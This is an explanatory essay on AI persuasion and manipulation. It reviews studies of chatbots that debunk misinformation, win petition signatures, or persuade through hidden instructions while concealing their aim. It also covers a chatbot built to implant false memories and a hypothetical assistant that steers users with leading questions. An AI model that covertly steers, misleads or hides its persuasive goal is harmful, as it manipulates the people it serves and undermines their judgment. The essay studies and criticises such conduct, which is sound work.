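In the same experiments, people relied on feedback to judge which AI to follow. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the first AI 38% of the time and the second 48%. The parent gets almost no feedback, because one child's history is very little evidence about the vaccine.

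### Whether people can judge better alone

People would need less protection from misleading AI systems if talking to an AI taught them to check claims for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for such learning in 67 people over four weeks. Each person did three sessions, two weeks apart, with the same steps:

1. They judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes.
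2. They discussed each item with GPT-4o, which had searched the web and argued for the right verdict, and then judged it again.
3. They judged new items without help.

The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points. But people did not get better at judging items without help. Their unaided accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first. The plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a large improvement is unlikely. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks, because people became worse at spotting fakes.

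Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. The experiment can't show this, because nobody did the same sessions without AI. People may have been tired by the end of a session or put in less effort as the weeks went by. The evidence that people learned nothing useful is stronger than the evidence that the AI made them worse. Yet 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the AI to saying it was helping or teaching them.

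An AI that tells people the answer may be a poor teacher. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions (r = 0.29). But this was one of many correlations that Rani and colleagues checked, and the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a questioning chatbot against a proper control group, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The researchers used real photographs with false captions. The chatbot asked people a question at each of five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, before it gave a verdict. Other participants got a written explanation, links to sources or unrelated news.

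Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true from false (d = 0.097), while links and written explanations made no detectable difference. A week later, the chatbot group had no advantage left. If anything, it had lost ground to the control group, though chance could explain that (p = 0.09). One session of questions and guidance from the chatbot was evidently not enough to teach people the method.

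Inoculation against misinformation means showing people a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they can practise refuting it before they meet a stronger one. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot that started by defending a false claim, such as that brushing your teeth every day damages the enamel. When people disagreed, it pressed them to find evidence and explain what was wrong with the claim, which GPT-4o had done for people in Rani and colleagues' study.

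The analysis covered 61 people, who each did four short lessons on different topics. Each lesson ended with a persuasive but false essay. People prepared for one of these essays with the chatbot, for another by reading an essay that supported the truth, and for a third by writing their own refutation. They did not prepare for the fourth. The table shows how far people's certainty about the true claim fell on a 15-point scale.

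| Preparation | Fall after the false essay | Fall over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Writing | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reading | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The chatbot did best on the measure in the middle column, and its advantage over no preparation was statistically significant when Szabó and colleagues compared the two directly. But there was no significant difference in a test of all four conditions together, or in a model that allowed for differences between people and topics. Over the whole lesson, reading did best. The two columns aren't fully consistent, probably because the researchers removed outlying scores before their analysis.

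Even a clear win for the chatbot would not have settled the main question. Participants read the false essay straight after the preparation, and it used the same misconceptions they had just practised refuting. Rani and colleagues' test was harder because people had to judge items they had never discussed. The participants in the inoculation study also mostly believed the truth already. The method might therefore help someone keep a sound belief about vaccines, but it would have to work differently for the parent.

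### Whether behaviour follows

In the last of the conspiracy experiments, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people would post, although three of the four models had raised belief in it. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, though nobody actually published these posts.

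Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured real actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, and they counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

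The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. So an AI can get people to act, at least when the action is quick and nearly free.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures.

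| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the methods | 23.7 |
| Make a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

These correlations are inconclusive. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many people they got to sign, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. And because the correlations compare strategies rather than individuals, people whose attitudes improved may still have been more likely to sign.

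Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Attitudes and signing could therefore change independently. In a group of 50 supporters and 50 sceptics, for example, if facts moved every sceptic from 2 to 3 on a 7-point scale, the average attitude would rise by half a point, but the sceptics would still disagree with the petition and wouldn't sign it. Help with planning could get 20 supporters to sign, which would raise signing by 20 percentage points without changing the average attitude.

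If that is what happened, the results don't count against giving the parent facts. The parent starts out sceptical, and a plan for getting to the clinic is little use to someone who thinks the vaccine is dangerous. A plan might help later, if the parent accepts the vaccine but keeps putting off the appointment. But vaccinating a child is a much bigger step than signing a petition, and the chatbots that raised parents' intentions to give their children the HPV vaccine did not detectably increase vaccination.

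### Whether it happens in ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to talk to an AI about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spend four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for the next eight weeks.

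In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It could do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, but at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

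The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

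This explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is a much weaker argument. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden-argument conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the hidden arguments' effect may also have worn off, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but may have measured a hidden argument's effect weeks later.

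People in the hidden-argument group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably change more minds, but the persuasion would also be easier to detect.

### Whether one policy can stand for entrenched beliefs

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it, which should have made them easier to persuade. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Their data offer only a rough check on this, because an extreme survey answer doesn't necessarily reflect an entrenched belief. Hidden argument worked about equally well however far people's views were from neutral, while the open conversation may have worked slightly less well on people with more extreme views.

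An AI might get many more chances to influence an entrenched belief. Political subjects were rare in the experiment, with abortion making up 0.04% of conversations and immigration 0.3%, but these are averages, and the few people who care a great deal may raise such subjects more often. The parent might have a full conversation about vaccines whenever the child has a fever or a school form needs filling in. In a smaller test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that, for some of them, had hidden instructions to be positive about it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

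The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company would struggle to slip an unrelated policy into everyday conversations. It is much weaker evidence about AI advisers, because people who consult one have already raised the subject. For them, the open conversation is the better comparison, although its effect was on a mild opinion and the researchers didn't check whether it lasted. People who are sure of something may also ask questions that take it for granted, such as which vaccine ingredient does the most harm, and an AI could answer without challenging the belief. How much the conspiracy experiments matter in everyday life depends on how often people bring a firm false belief to an AI and let it argue back, which none of these experiments measured.

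## When drawing out reasons becomes manipulation

When an AI argues with a parent about vaccines, the parent can see which way it is pushing, but this is harder to see when the AI only asks questions. Suppose a developer has set up an assistant to get parents to vaccinate, and a parent asks it about the measles vaccine. The assistant asks what the parent knows about measles in small children, whether the vaccinated children they know are healthy, and how they would feel if their daughter caught the disease. It offers no opinion, states no facts, never asks what worries the parent about the vaccine, and never mentions its aim. The parent decides to vaccinate and can explain why in their own words.

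The decision is good and nobody lied, but many people would still be uneasy about how the parent reached it. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what manipulation is, and whether this assistant manipulated the parent depends on the definition.

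### What makes an influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on people's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried. By this standard, nutrition labels aren't manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is.

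The assistant seems to fit the definition. The parent sees every question but not the rule the assistant used to choose them, and would find it hard to notice the missing ones. The assistant also exploits a weakness, because people give too much weight to whatever they have just been thinking about.

The usual objection is that some manipulation is obvious. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. The target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use these tactics are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but fallible sign of manipulation. The assistant's question about how the parent would feel if their daughter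 caught measles could work as a guilt trip even if the parent saw through it.

A second group of definitions concerns what manipulation does to reasoning. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson describes it as influence that bypasses or subverts people's rational capacities. The assistant relies on the parent's reasoning rather than bypassing it, as subliminal messages are supposed to, but it may still subvert it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly, including by getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the parent trusts the vaccine because a neighbour's child is fine, the assistant has led them to the right choice for a poor reason.

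In his own early account, published in 1996, Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to produce faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The assistant produces a fault in the parent's attention by keeping it away from the safety of the vaccine, which is what the parent most needed to think about. It hasn't given the parent any false beliefs, and some fear of measles is appropriate.

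Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. If the manipulator's standard applies, a developer who sincerely thinks that parents needn't consider side effects hasn't tricked anyone, but under an objective standard the developer's sincerity makes no difference. Noggle has since broadened the account, defining manipulation in a 2025 book as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. This definition also covers people who give in to pressure against their better judgment.

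In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) rejects that definition because manipulators can also prevent mistakes, as when a doctor manipulates a patient into having a necessary operation. He doubts that any one definition covers every case. He relies most on defining manipulation as trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", and offers a broader version that replaces "trickery" with "influence".

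In one of Sunstein's examples, a doctor says that a pill can halve a patient's yearly risk of a stroke. This is true, but the risk only falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the doctor chose the more alarming wording because it works better. Sunstein considers this at least mildly manipulative. An assistant could do the same by asking, "Would you like to halve your risk of a stroke?" The vaccine assistant also leaves the parent free to reflect, but only on material chosen to produce one answer.

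So each definition gives some reason to call the assistant manipulative, but the remedies differ. If the assistant announced its aim, its influence would no longer be hidden, but that alone would not correct the parent's poor reasons or misplaced attention. To correct those, the assistant would also have to ask about the parent's fears and make sure the parent heard about the studies.

Even if the assistant was manipulative, it didn't necessarily do wrong, since few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates them into staying away may be justified, but finding an honest way to help would still have been better. The same could be said of the assistant, which could easily have found an honest way to help the parent.

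Scholars also disagree about how much manipulation harms its target. Susser and colleagues argue that its deeper harm is to autonomy, people's ability to make decisions for their own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, objects that this loss of autonomy doesn't follow from the definition of manipulation, so researchers would have to test whether it really happens.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

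These definitions were written to describe human manipulators, and most refer to the manipulator's intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is more concerned with systems that learn to manipulate although nobody designed them to. It describes four features that a definition could use, and the right-hand column applies them to the vaccine assistant.

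| Mark | What it means | When the assistant would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | If the developer trained it on how many parents agreed to vaccinate |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect a goal | If it changes its questions to bring a doubtful parent back towards yes |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | If the parent doesn't know its aim |
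| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Probably not, unless getting round the parent's judgment is itself a harm |

Carroll and colleagues don't combine the marks into a final definition, because each causes problems. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. Deciding what counts as harm requires judging which changes of mind are good, and people will disagree about that most on political subjects.

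They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. This makes a guilt trip hard to classify, and it leaves open how much people have to know. The parent may know that they are talking to an AI, and even who made it, without knowing how it chooses its questions.

Developers can easily create this incentive by accident, because they often train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be why chatbots sound authoritative even when they are wrong, since raters who miss the mistake can reward the confident tone. A chatbot could likewise learn to ask leading questions if people gave higher ratings to conversations that ended in a firm decision.

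Some definitions would not count the result as manipulation if nobody intended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether the method shows people reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This definition suits AI systems better than one based on motives, because a system rewarded only for how many parents agree has nothing in its training that favours a good reason over a bad one.

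### Defending answers people never gave

The parent came up with the reasons, so they seem to be the parent's own. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can be wrong about whether their reasons are their own. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

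In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported a test with political opinions, which can be entrenched, unlike a preference for one stranger's face over another's. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their views on current issues, and the experimenters secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. Some participants then only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. Participants overall corrected only about half of the altered answers.

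When participants rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was much larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. People with better analytical skills were better at catching the changes, but people who were more involved in politics were not.

In this example of self-persuasion, the participants defended views that someone else had attributed to them. It is limited evidence about entrenched beliefs, because people caught half of the changes, and a parent who has feared a vaccine for years would surely notice if an assistant described them as a supporter. The parent might not notice a smaller change, though. Counsellors and questioning chatbots often sum up what a person has said, so an assistant could turn "I suppose measles might be worse"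 into "You feel that measles is the bigger danger" and then ask why. The parent could end up defending a stronger view than the one they had expressed.

Questions can also change what people remember. In research released in 2024, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions about it from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on a large language model. Five of the questions were misleading. One mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The language-model chatbot also confirmed and elaborated on people's mistaken answers. A control group did not get the misleading questions.

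Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the language-model chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey. The chatbot misled them on about 36% of the misleading questions. A week later, they still had about as many false memories.

The result shows that people can accept a claim inside a question without examining it. If an assistant asks, "When did you first notice her reaction to the injection?", the parent may try to remember a date before considering whether there was a reaction at all. The researchers built this chatbot to mislead, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants do the same.

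### A question chosen for its likely answer

Altered answers and false details are easy to condemn, but someone can steer a decision without either, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge by choosing what to investigate. The same mathematics applies to an assistant that chooses what to ask.

Suppose a company that sells iron supplements runs a health assistant. A tired user thinks there is a 30% chance they are low in iron, and will buy the supplement if that chance reaches 50%. The assistant could suggest a blood test, which would settle the question. Instead it asks, "Do you often feel worn out by mid-afternoon?" Everyone who is low in iron would say yes, and so would 3 in 7 of those who aren't.

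The chance that the user says yes is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of that 0.6 comes from cases where the user is low in iron, so after a yes, the user should put the chance of low iron at 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, and they buy. After a no, the chance is zero, and they don't. The user therefore buys 60% of the time, although the answer was honest and they reasoned correctly. With a blood test, they would buy 30% of the time.

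| What the user finds out | Buys | Buys without needing it | Needs it but doesn't buy | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Answer to the chosen question | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Result of a blood test | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows that only the company benefited from the question. The company went from selling nothing to selling to 60% of users, but users made the wrong decision exactly as often as they would have without the conversation. (A user who buys at 50% must regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.)

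Correct reasoning limits what the company can achieve. If 4 in 7 of the people with normal iron would say yes, a yes should raise the user's belief only to 43%, and they wouldn't buy. More generally, a user who follows Bayes' rule can't expect a question to move their belief in a particular direction, so their possible beliefs afterwards must average the original 30%. If they buy only when they are at least 50% sure, they can buy at most 60% of the time.

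That limit disappears if the user doesn't realise that the assistant chose the question for its likely answer. Suppose they think it is a question a doctor might ask, to which only 1 in 10 people with normal iron would say yes. If they answer yes, they will think there is an 81% chance that they are low in iron (0.3 / 0.37), when they should think 50%. The company could even have the assistant ask, "Do you sometimes feel tired?" Everyone says yes to that, so the answer should leave their estimate at 30%. If they still treat it as a doctor's question, they will reach 81% and buy every time.

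The first version is hard to call manipulation under any of the main definitions. The user knows how the company picked the question, has no false beliefs and weighs the answer correctly. They have still lost something, because an adviser on their side would have suggested the blood test. The second version works only because the user misunderstands the question, so it is both hidden influence and trickery. Real users are probably closer to the second version, because the debaters made little allowance for having searched for arguments on only one side.

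### Telling people about the aim

If hidden selection does the damage, one practical test is to reveal the aim and see how much of the influence is left. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tried this in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults and published the results in August. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Everyone heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers then randomly assigned what else people saw:

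- nothing
- a label saying that the chatbot was an AI
- the same label, plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the text of those instructions and the fact that they told it to hide its goal

| What people saw | Rise in support (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because 98 to 99% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Revealing the instructions cut the rise roughly in half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The chatbot had no information about what people had seen, so it couldn't have adapted to it. The study had no untreated group, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the figures in each row.

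People who saw the instructions also argued back more in their heads, rated the chatbot as more manipulative and colder, and were more willing to penalize the campaign. They did not become significantly angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen nothing.

Sound reasoning could also produce a drop like this, so the drop doesn't show that half of the influence was manipulation. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a policy would work and then hears a good case for it. If they think a neutral adviser is three times as likely to make that case when the policy works as when it doesn't, they should become 75% sure. A campaign's chatbot would argue for the policy either way, though with weaker facts if the policy were bad. If that makes its case only 1.5 times as likely when the policy works as when it doesn't, they should become 60% sure. Learning the chatbot's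 aim would then cut their change of mind from 25 points to 10, even though they reasoned well both times with what they knew.

Ordinary caution and manipulation can therefore both be part of the explanation. If people became more cautious because they finally understood the source, then hiding the aim had earned the chatbot trust it didn't deserve. But they may also have become too cautious and dismissed good evidence. The warning revealed that the chatbot was supposed to conceal its goal, which would make many people suspicious even of true statements. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they can't tell which part mattered.

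A better test would check whether disclosure makes people reject a chatbot's false claims more than its true ones. If it does, people are judging the evidence better, and if they reject both equally, they are only discounting the source. The experiment didn't measure this. It also used policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research, and its chatbot argued instead of asking questions. Disclosure might matter more for a questioning assistant, because people may be slower to suspect that a question is meant to persuade them.

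The remaining 6.3 points can't have depended on a hidden aim, since people had read the instructions. This is some evidence that open argument can still change minds. But influence that survives disclosure isn't necessarily good, because the chatbot may have kept part of its influence by making false claims, as persuasive chatbots often do.

### Whether the conversation could have ended differently

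Another test is to change what the user says and see whether the assistant leads them to a different conclusion. Doctors don't give the MMR vaccine to children with severely weakened immune systems, because it contains live viruses. A parent of such a child could answer all the vaccine assistant's questions honestly and still be led to agree to the vaccine, because the assistant never asks about the child's health. That would show that the parent's answers weren't deciding the outcome, and that steering people towards a conclusion that is usually right can hurt someone.

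The iron assistant would pass this test, however, because its question leads 40% of users to decide against the supplement. The conversation still does users no good on average, so it isn't enough that a different ending was possible. It would be more revealing to ask whether an adviser with no stake in the outcome would have chosen the same questions, since a doctor, for example, would have ordered the blood test.

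A third test is to ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Sunstein observes that people who learn they have been manipulated tend to feel betrayed or used and ask why nobody let them decide for themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users both how they would like a system to influence them and, after a change, whether they approve of it. An advantage of this approach is that it relies on what users say they want instead of a researcher's idea of what is good for them.

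Choice blindness is a serious problem for this test. Strandberg's participants would presumably have endorsed many of the views the experimenters had attributed to them, since they had just given reasons for them. Approval means little unless users first learn what the system was trying to do and which questions it avoided. Even then, a user whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values. A parent who now trusts the vaccine may be glad that someone steered them. Sunstein allows that people can be grateful for a deception that really was for their benefit, but their gratitude doesn't show that they would have agreed to it beforehand.

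*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effect of AI with the effect of a process many people already consider fair, which avoids relying on users' approval. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views on a set of policies, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the policies in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then gives its views again. People can accept this as a good way for opinion to change without agreeing on which way it should change.

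The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest concerned energy, voting, taxes and benefits. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had three-quarters of them discuss some of the proposals with one of six AI models. The others talked to the AI about travel. The models were supposed to act as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

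Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations (p = 0.02 for the general policies and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have mattered. The six models had similar effects, although users rated some as far more enjoyable and accurate than others.

The AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, though. The average gap between them was essentially unchanged (+0.03 points on a 0 to 10 scale), whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than other citizens to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test that explanation.

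This is moderately reassuring about ordinary assistants, but it doesn't test for manipulation. A chatbot that used leading questions to push everyone towards whatever the polls had favoured would score very well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results don't imply similar causes, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. An assistant might also be right where a poll was wrong, or have information that came out after the poll. The comparison is most useful as a warning sign, for example if an assistant moved people away from a poll's result and towards something that benefited its developer.

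### Arguments that intrude and nudges that inform

An assistant that argues openly hides nothing and gives people reasons they can judge. But the philosopher George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with them for their own good. It can express distrust of their ability to find and weigh the evidence, and it can take away their chance to work through the question themselves.

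Suppose a parent asks an assistant only when the second dose of the measles vaccine is due, and the assistant replies with ten studies on vaccine safety. Even if the studies are sound and the aim is obvious, the assistant has assumed that the parent can't be trusted to think about safety without help. Tsai's objection has less force if the parent asked for the assistant's opinion, or if other people are at risk. A parent's decision about measles affects the child and the child's classmates, and protecting them isn't paternalism towards the parent. Tsai's argument shows that being open and rational isn't always enough to respect someone, but it doesn't show that open argument is usually wrong.

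Neil Levy questioned the opposite assumption, that influences other than argument bypass people's reason. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default, and critics often call them manipulative. In a 2019 article subtitled *Nudging is Giving Reasons*, Levy argued that many nudges work by giving people evidence. If a clinic books a vaccination appointment for every child and lets parents cancel, parents can reasonably infer that the clinic recommends the vaccination. Those who keep the appointment for that reason have responded to expert advice. Sunstein agrees that defaults can convey such information, but he is more worried about defaults that work because people never get round to changing them.

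Levy's argument applies to questions too. A doctor who asks whether a child has had the measles vaccine implies that it matters, and a parent is sensible to believe this. But the implication is only as reliable as the doctor's reasons for asking. The user of the iron assistant made the same inference, taking a question about tiredness as a sign that tiredness was good evidence of low iron, but the company had picked the question because so many people would say yes to it.

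## Whether an AI adviser should ask or argue

Most AI assistants aren't trying to sell a supplement, but they still have to choose how to answer someone who seems to be wrong, and any choice will steer that person a little. An AI adviser (a general assistant that someone consults about what to believe or do) could give its view and the evidence, or it could ask about the person's reasons and withhold its own view.

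### The case for asking first

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, wanted AI to help people reason better about moral questions. They rejected two other designs. In the first, the machine works out what is right and people obey it. They objected that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, and that people who only obey would lose practice at judging for themselves. In the second, users tell the machine what they value and it recommends whatever fits. A Catholic, for example, might choose an adviser designed by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers objected that users could follow its advice without understanding the reasoning, and that it would never prompt them to question their initial values.

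Their own proposal is modelled on Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife helping other people give birth to their ideas. The user answers the moral question first. The assistant then checks whether the facts support the judgment, whether the important words are clear and whether the reasoning is valid. The assistant also warns users who are too tired or hungry to decide well, but the user has the final word. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve people's morals better than human teachers only if it built up their ability to decide for themselves instead of trying to steer their behaviour.

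Some of the Socratic assistant's questions are really arguments, though. Lara and Deckers suggest that it ask "What makes you think that?", but also "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" Even they expected a Socratic assistant to speak up when the facts contradicted the user.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) extends the case for asking to every kind of decision. Koralus expects people to need AI's help as life gets more complicated, because they may otherwise face more choices than they can handle. But relying on that help may lead them to live by priorities that somebody else built into the system. Personalized nudges would make this worse, because people who each see a different nudge can't easily compare what they saw and object.

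Koralus's model for a better assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject and accepts that they may answer them differently. The goal is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for a question), a judgment that the person would keep whichever reasonable question came up next. Suppose someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would choose the same meal after careful thought. The app then shows a large notice about today's most popular dishes, and the person orders one for fear of missing out. They wouldn't stand by that reason after thinking about it, so the app has interfered with their judgment, even though the notice may be accurate and the fish is still on the menu.

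Koralus argues that an assistant must be looking for the truth itself to help someone else find it. This standard is stricter than a preference for questions over statements. Koralus accepts that a question can contain manipulative rhetoric, and that a tutor's opinions affect which questions students hear.

The standard also leaves room for argument. Koralus's main example is someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and then considers a person reading the correct time from a broken watch. Most people decide, without any new information, that this isn't knowledge. The parent who fears the measles vaccine can't work out by reflection alone what the autism studies found. Koralus cites the experiments on conspiracy theories as an early sign that AI can change people's views while leaving them in charge of their own judgment, and the AI in those experiments openly used evidence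 to argue.

### The case for giving an answer

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus accuses Socrates of asking questions to avoid giving answers that others could attack. The same complaint applies to an AI adviser that has a view but doesn't state it. Users can't check the view or ask what it is based on, even though it may still determine which questions the adviser asks them.

In 2023 the philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels proposed a different kind of Socratic AI, with several interlocutors that each argue from a particular moral tradition. A user would know each one's tradition and could compare their arguments. Lara and Deckers wanted a single assistant with no bias towards any values or ethical theory. But they also wanted ethics experts to help configure it, and wanted it to point out when a user strayed far from common sense, so somebody would have to choose the experts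 and decide what counted as common sense.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues), published in October 2026, suggests that an assistant with no assigned opinion isn't necessarily neutral. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either told the AI which of the two sides to defend or gave it no instruction about which side to take. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

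| What the researchers told the AI | Estimated shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Defend "not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Defend "too far" | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| Nothing about which side to take | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

With no assigned side, the AI moved people by nearly 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about as much as when it argued for the "too far" position. It may have picked up a leaning in training, or there may be fewer good arguments for the other side. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

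An AI adviser also has practical reasons to give an answer rather than ask questions. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants to know before taking them, and may not have time for a series of questions. And people who ask for an answer have already decided how they want to use their adviser, so it would be odd to override that decision for the sake of their autonomy.

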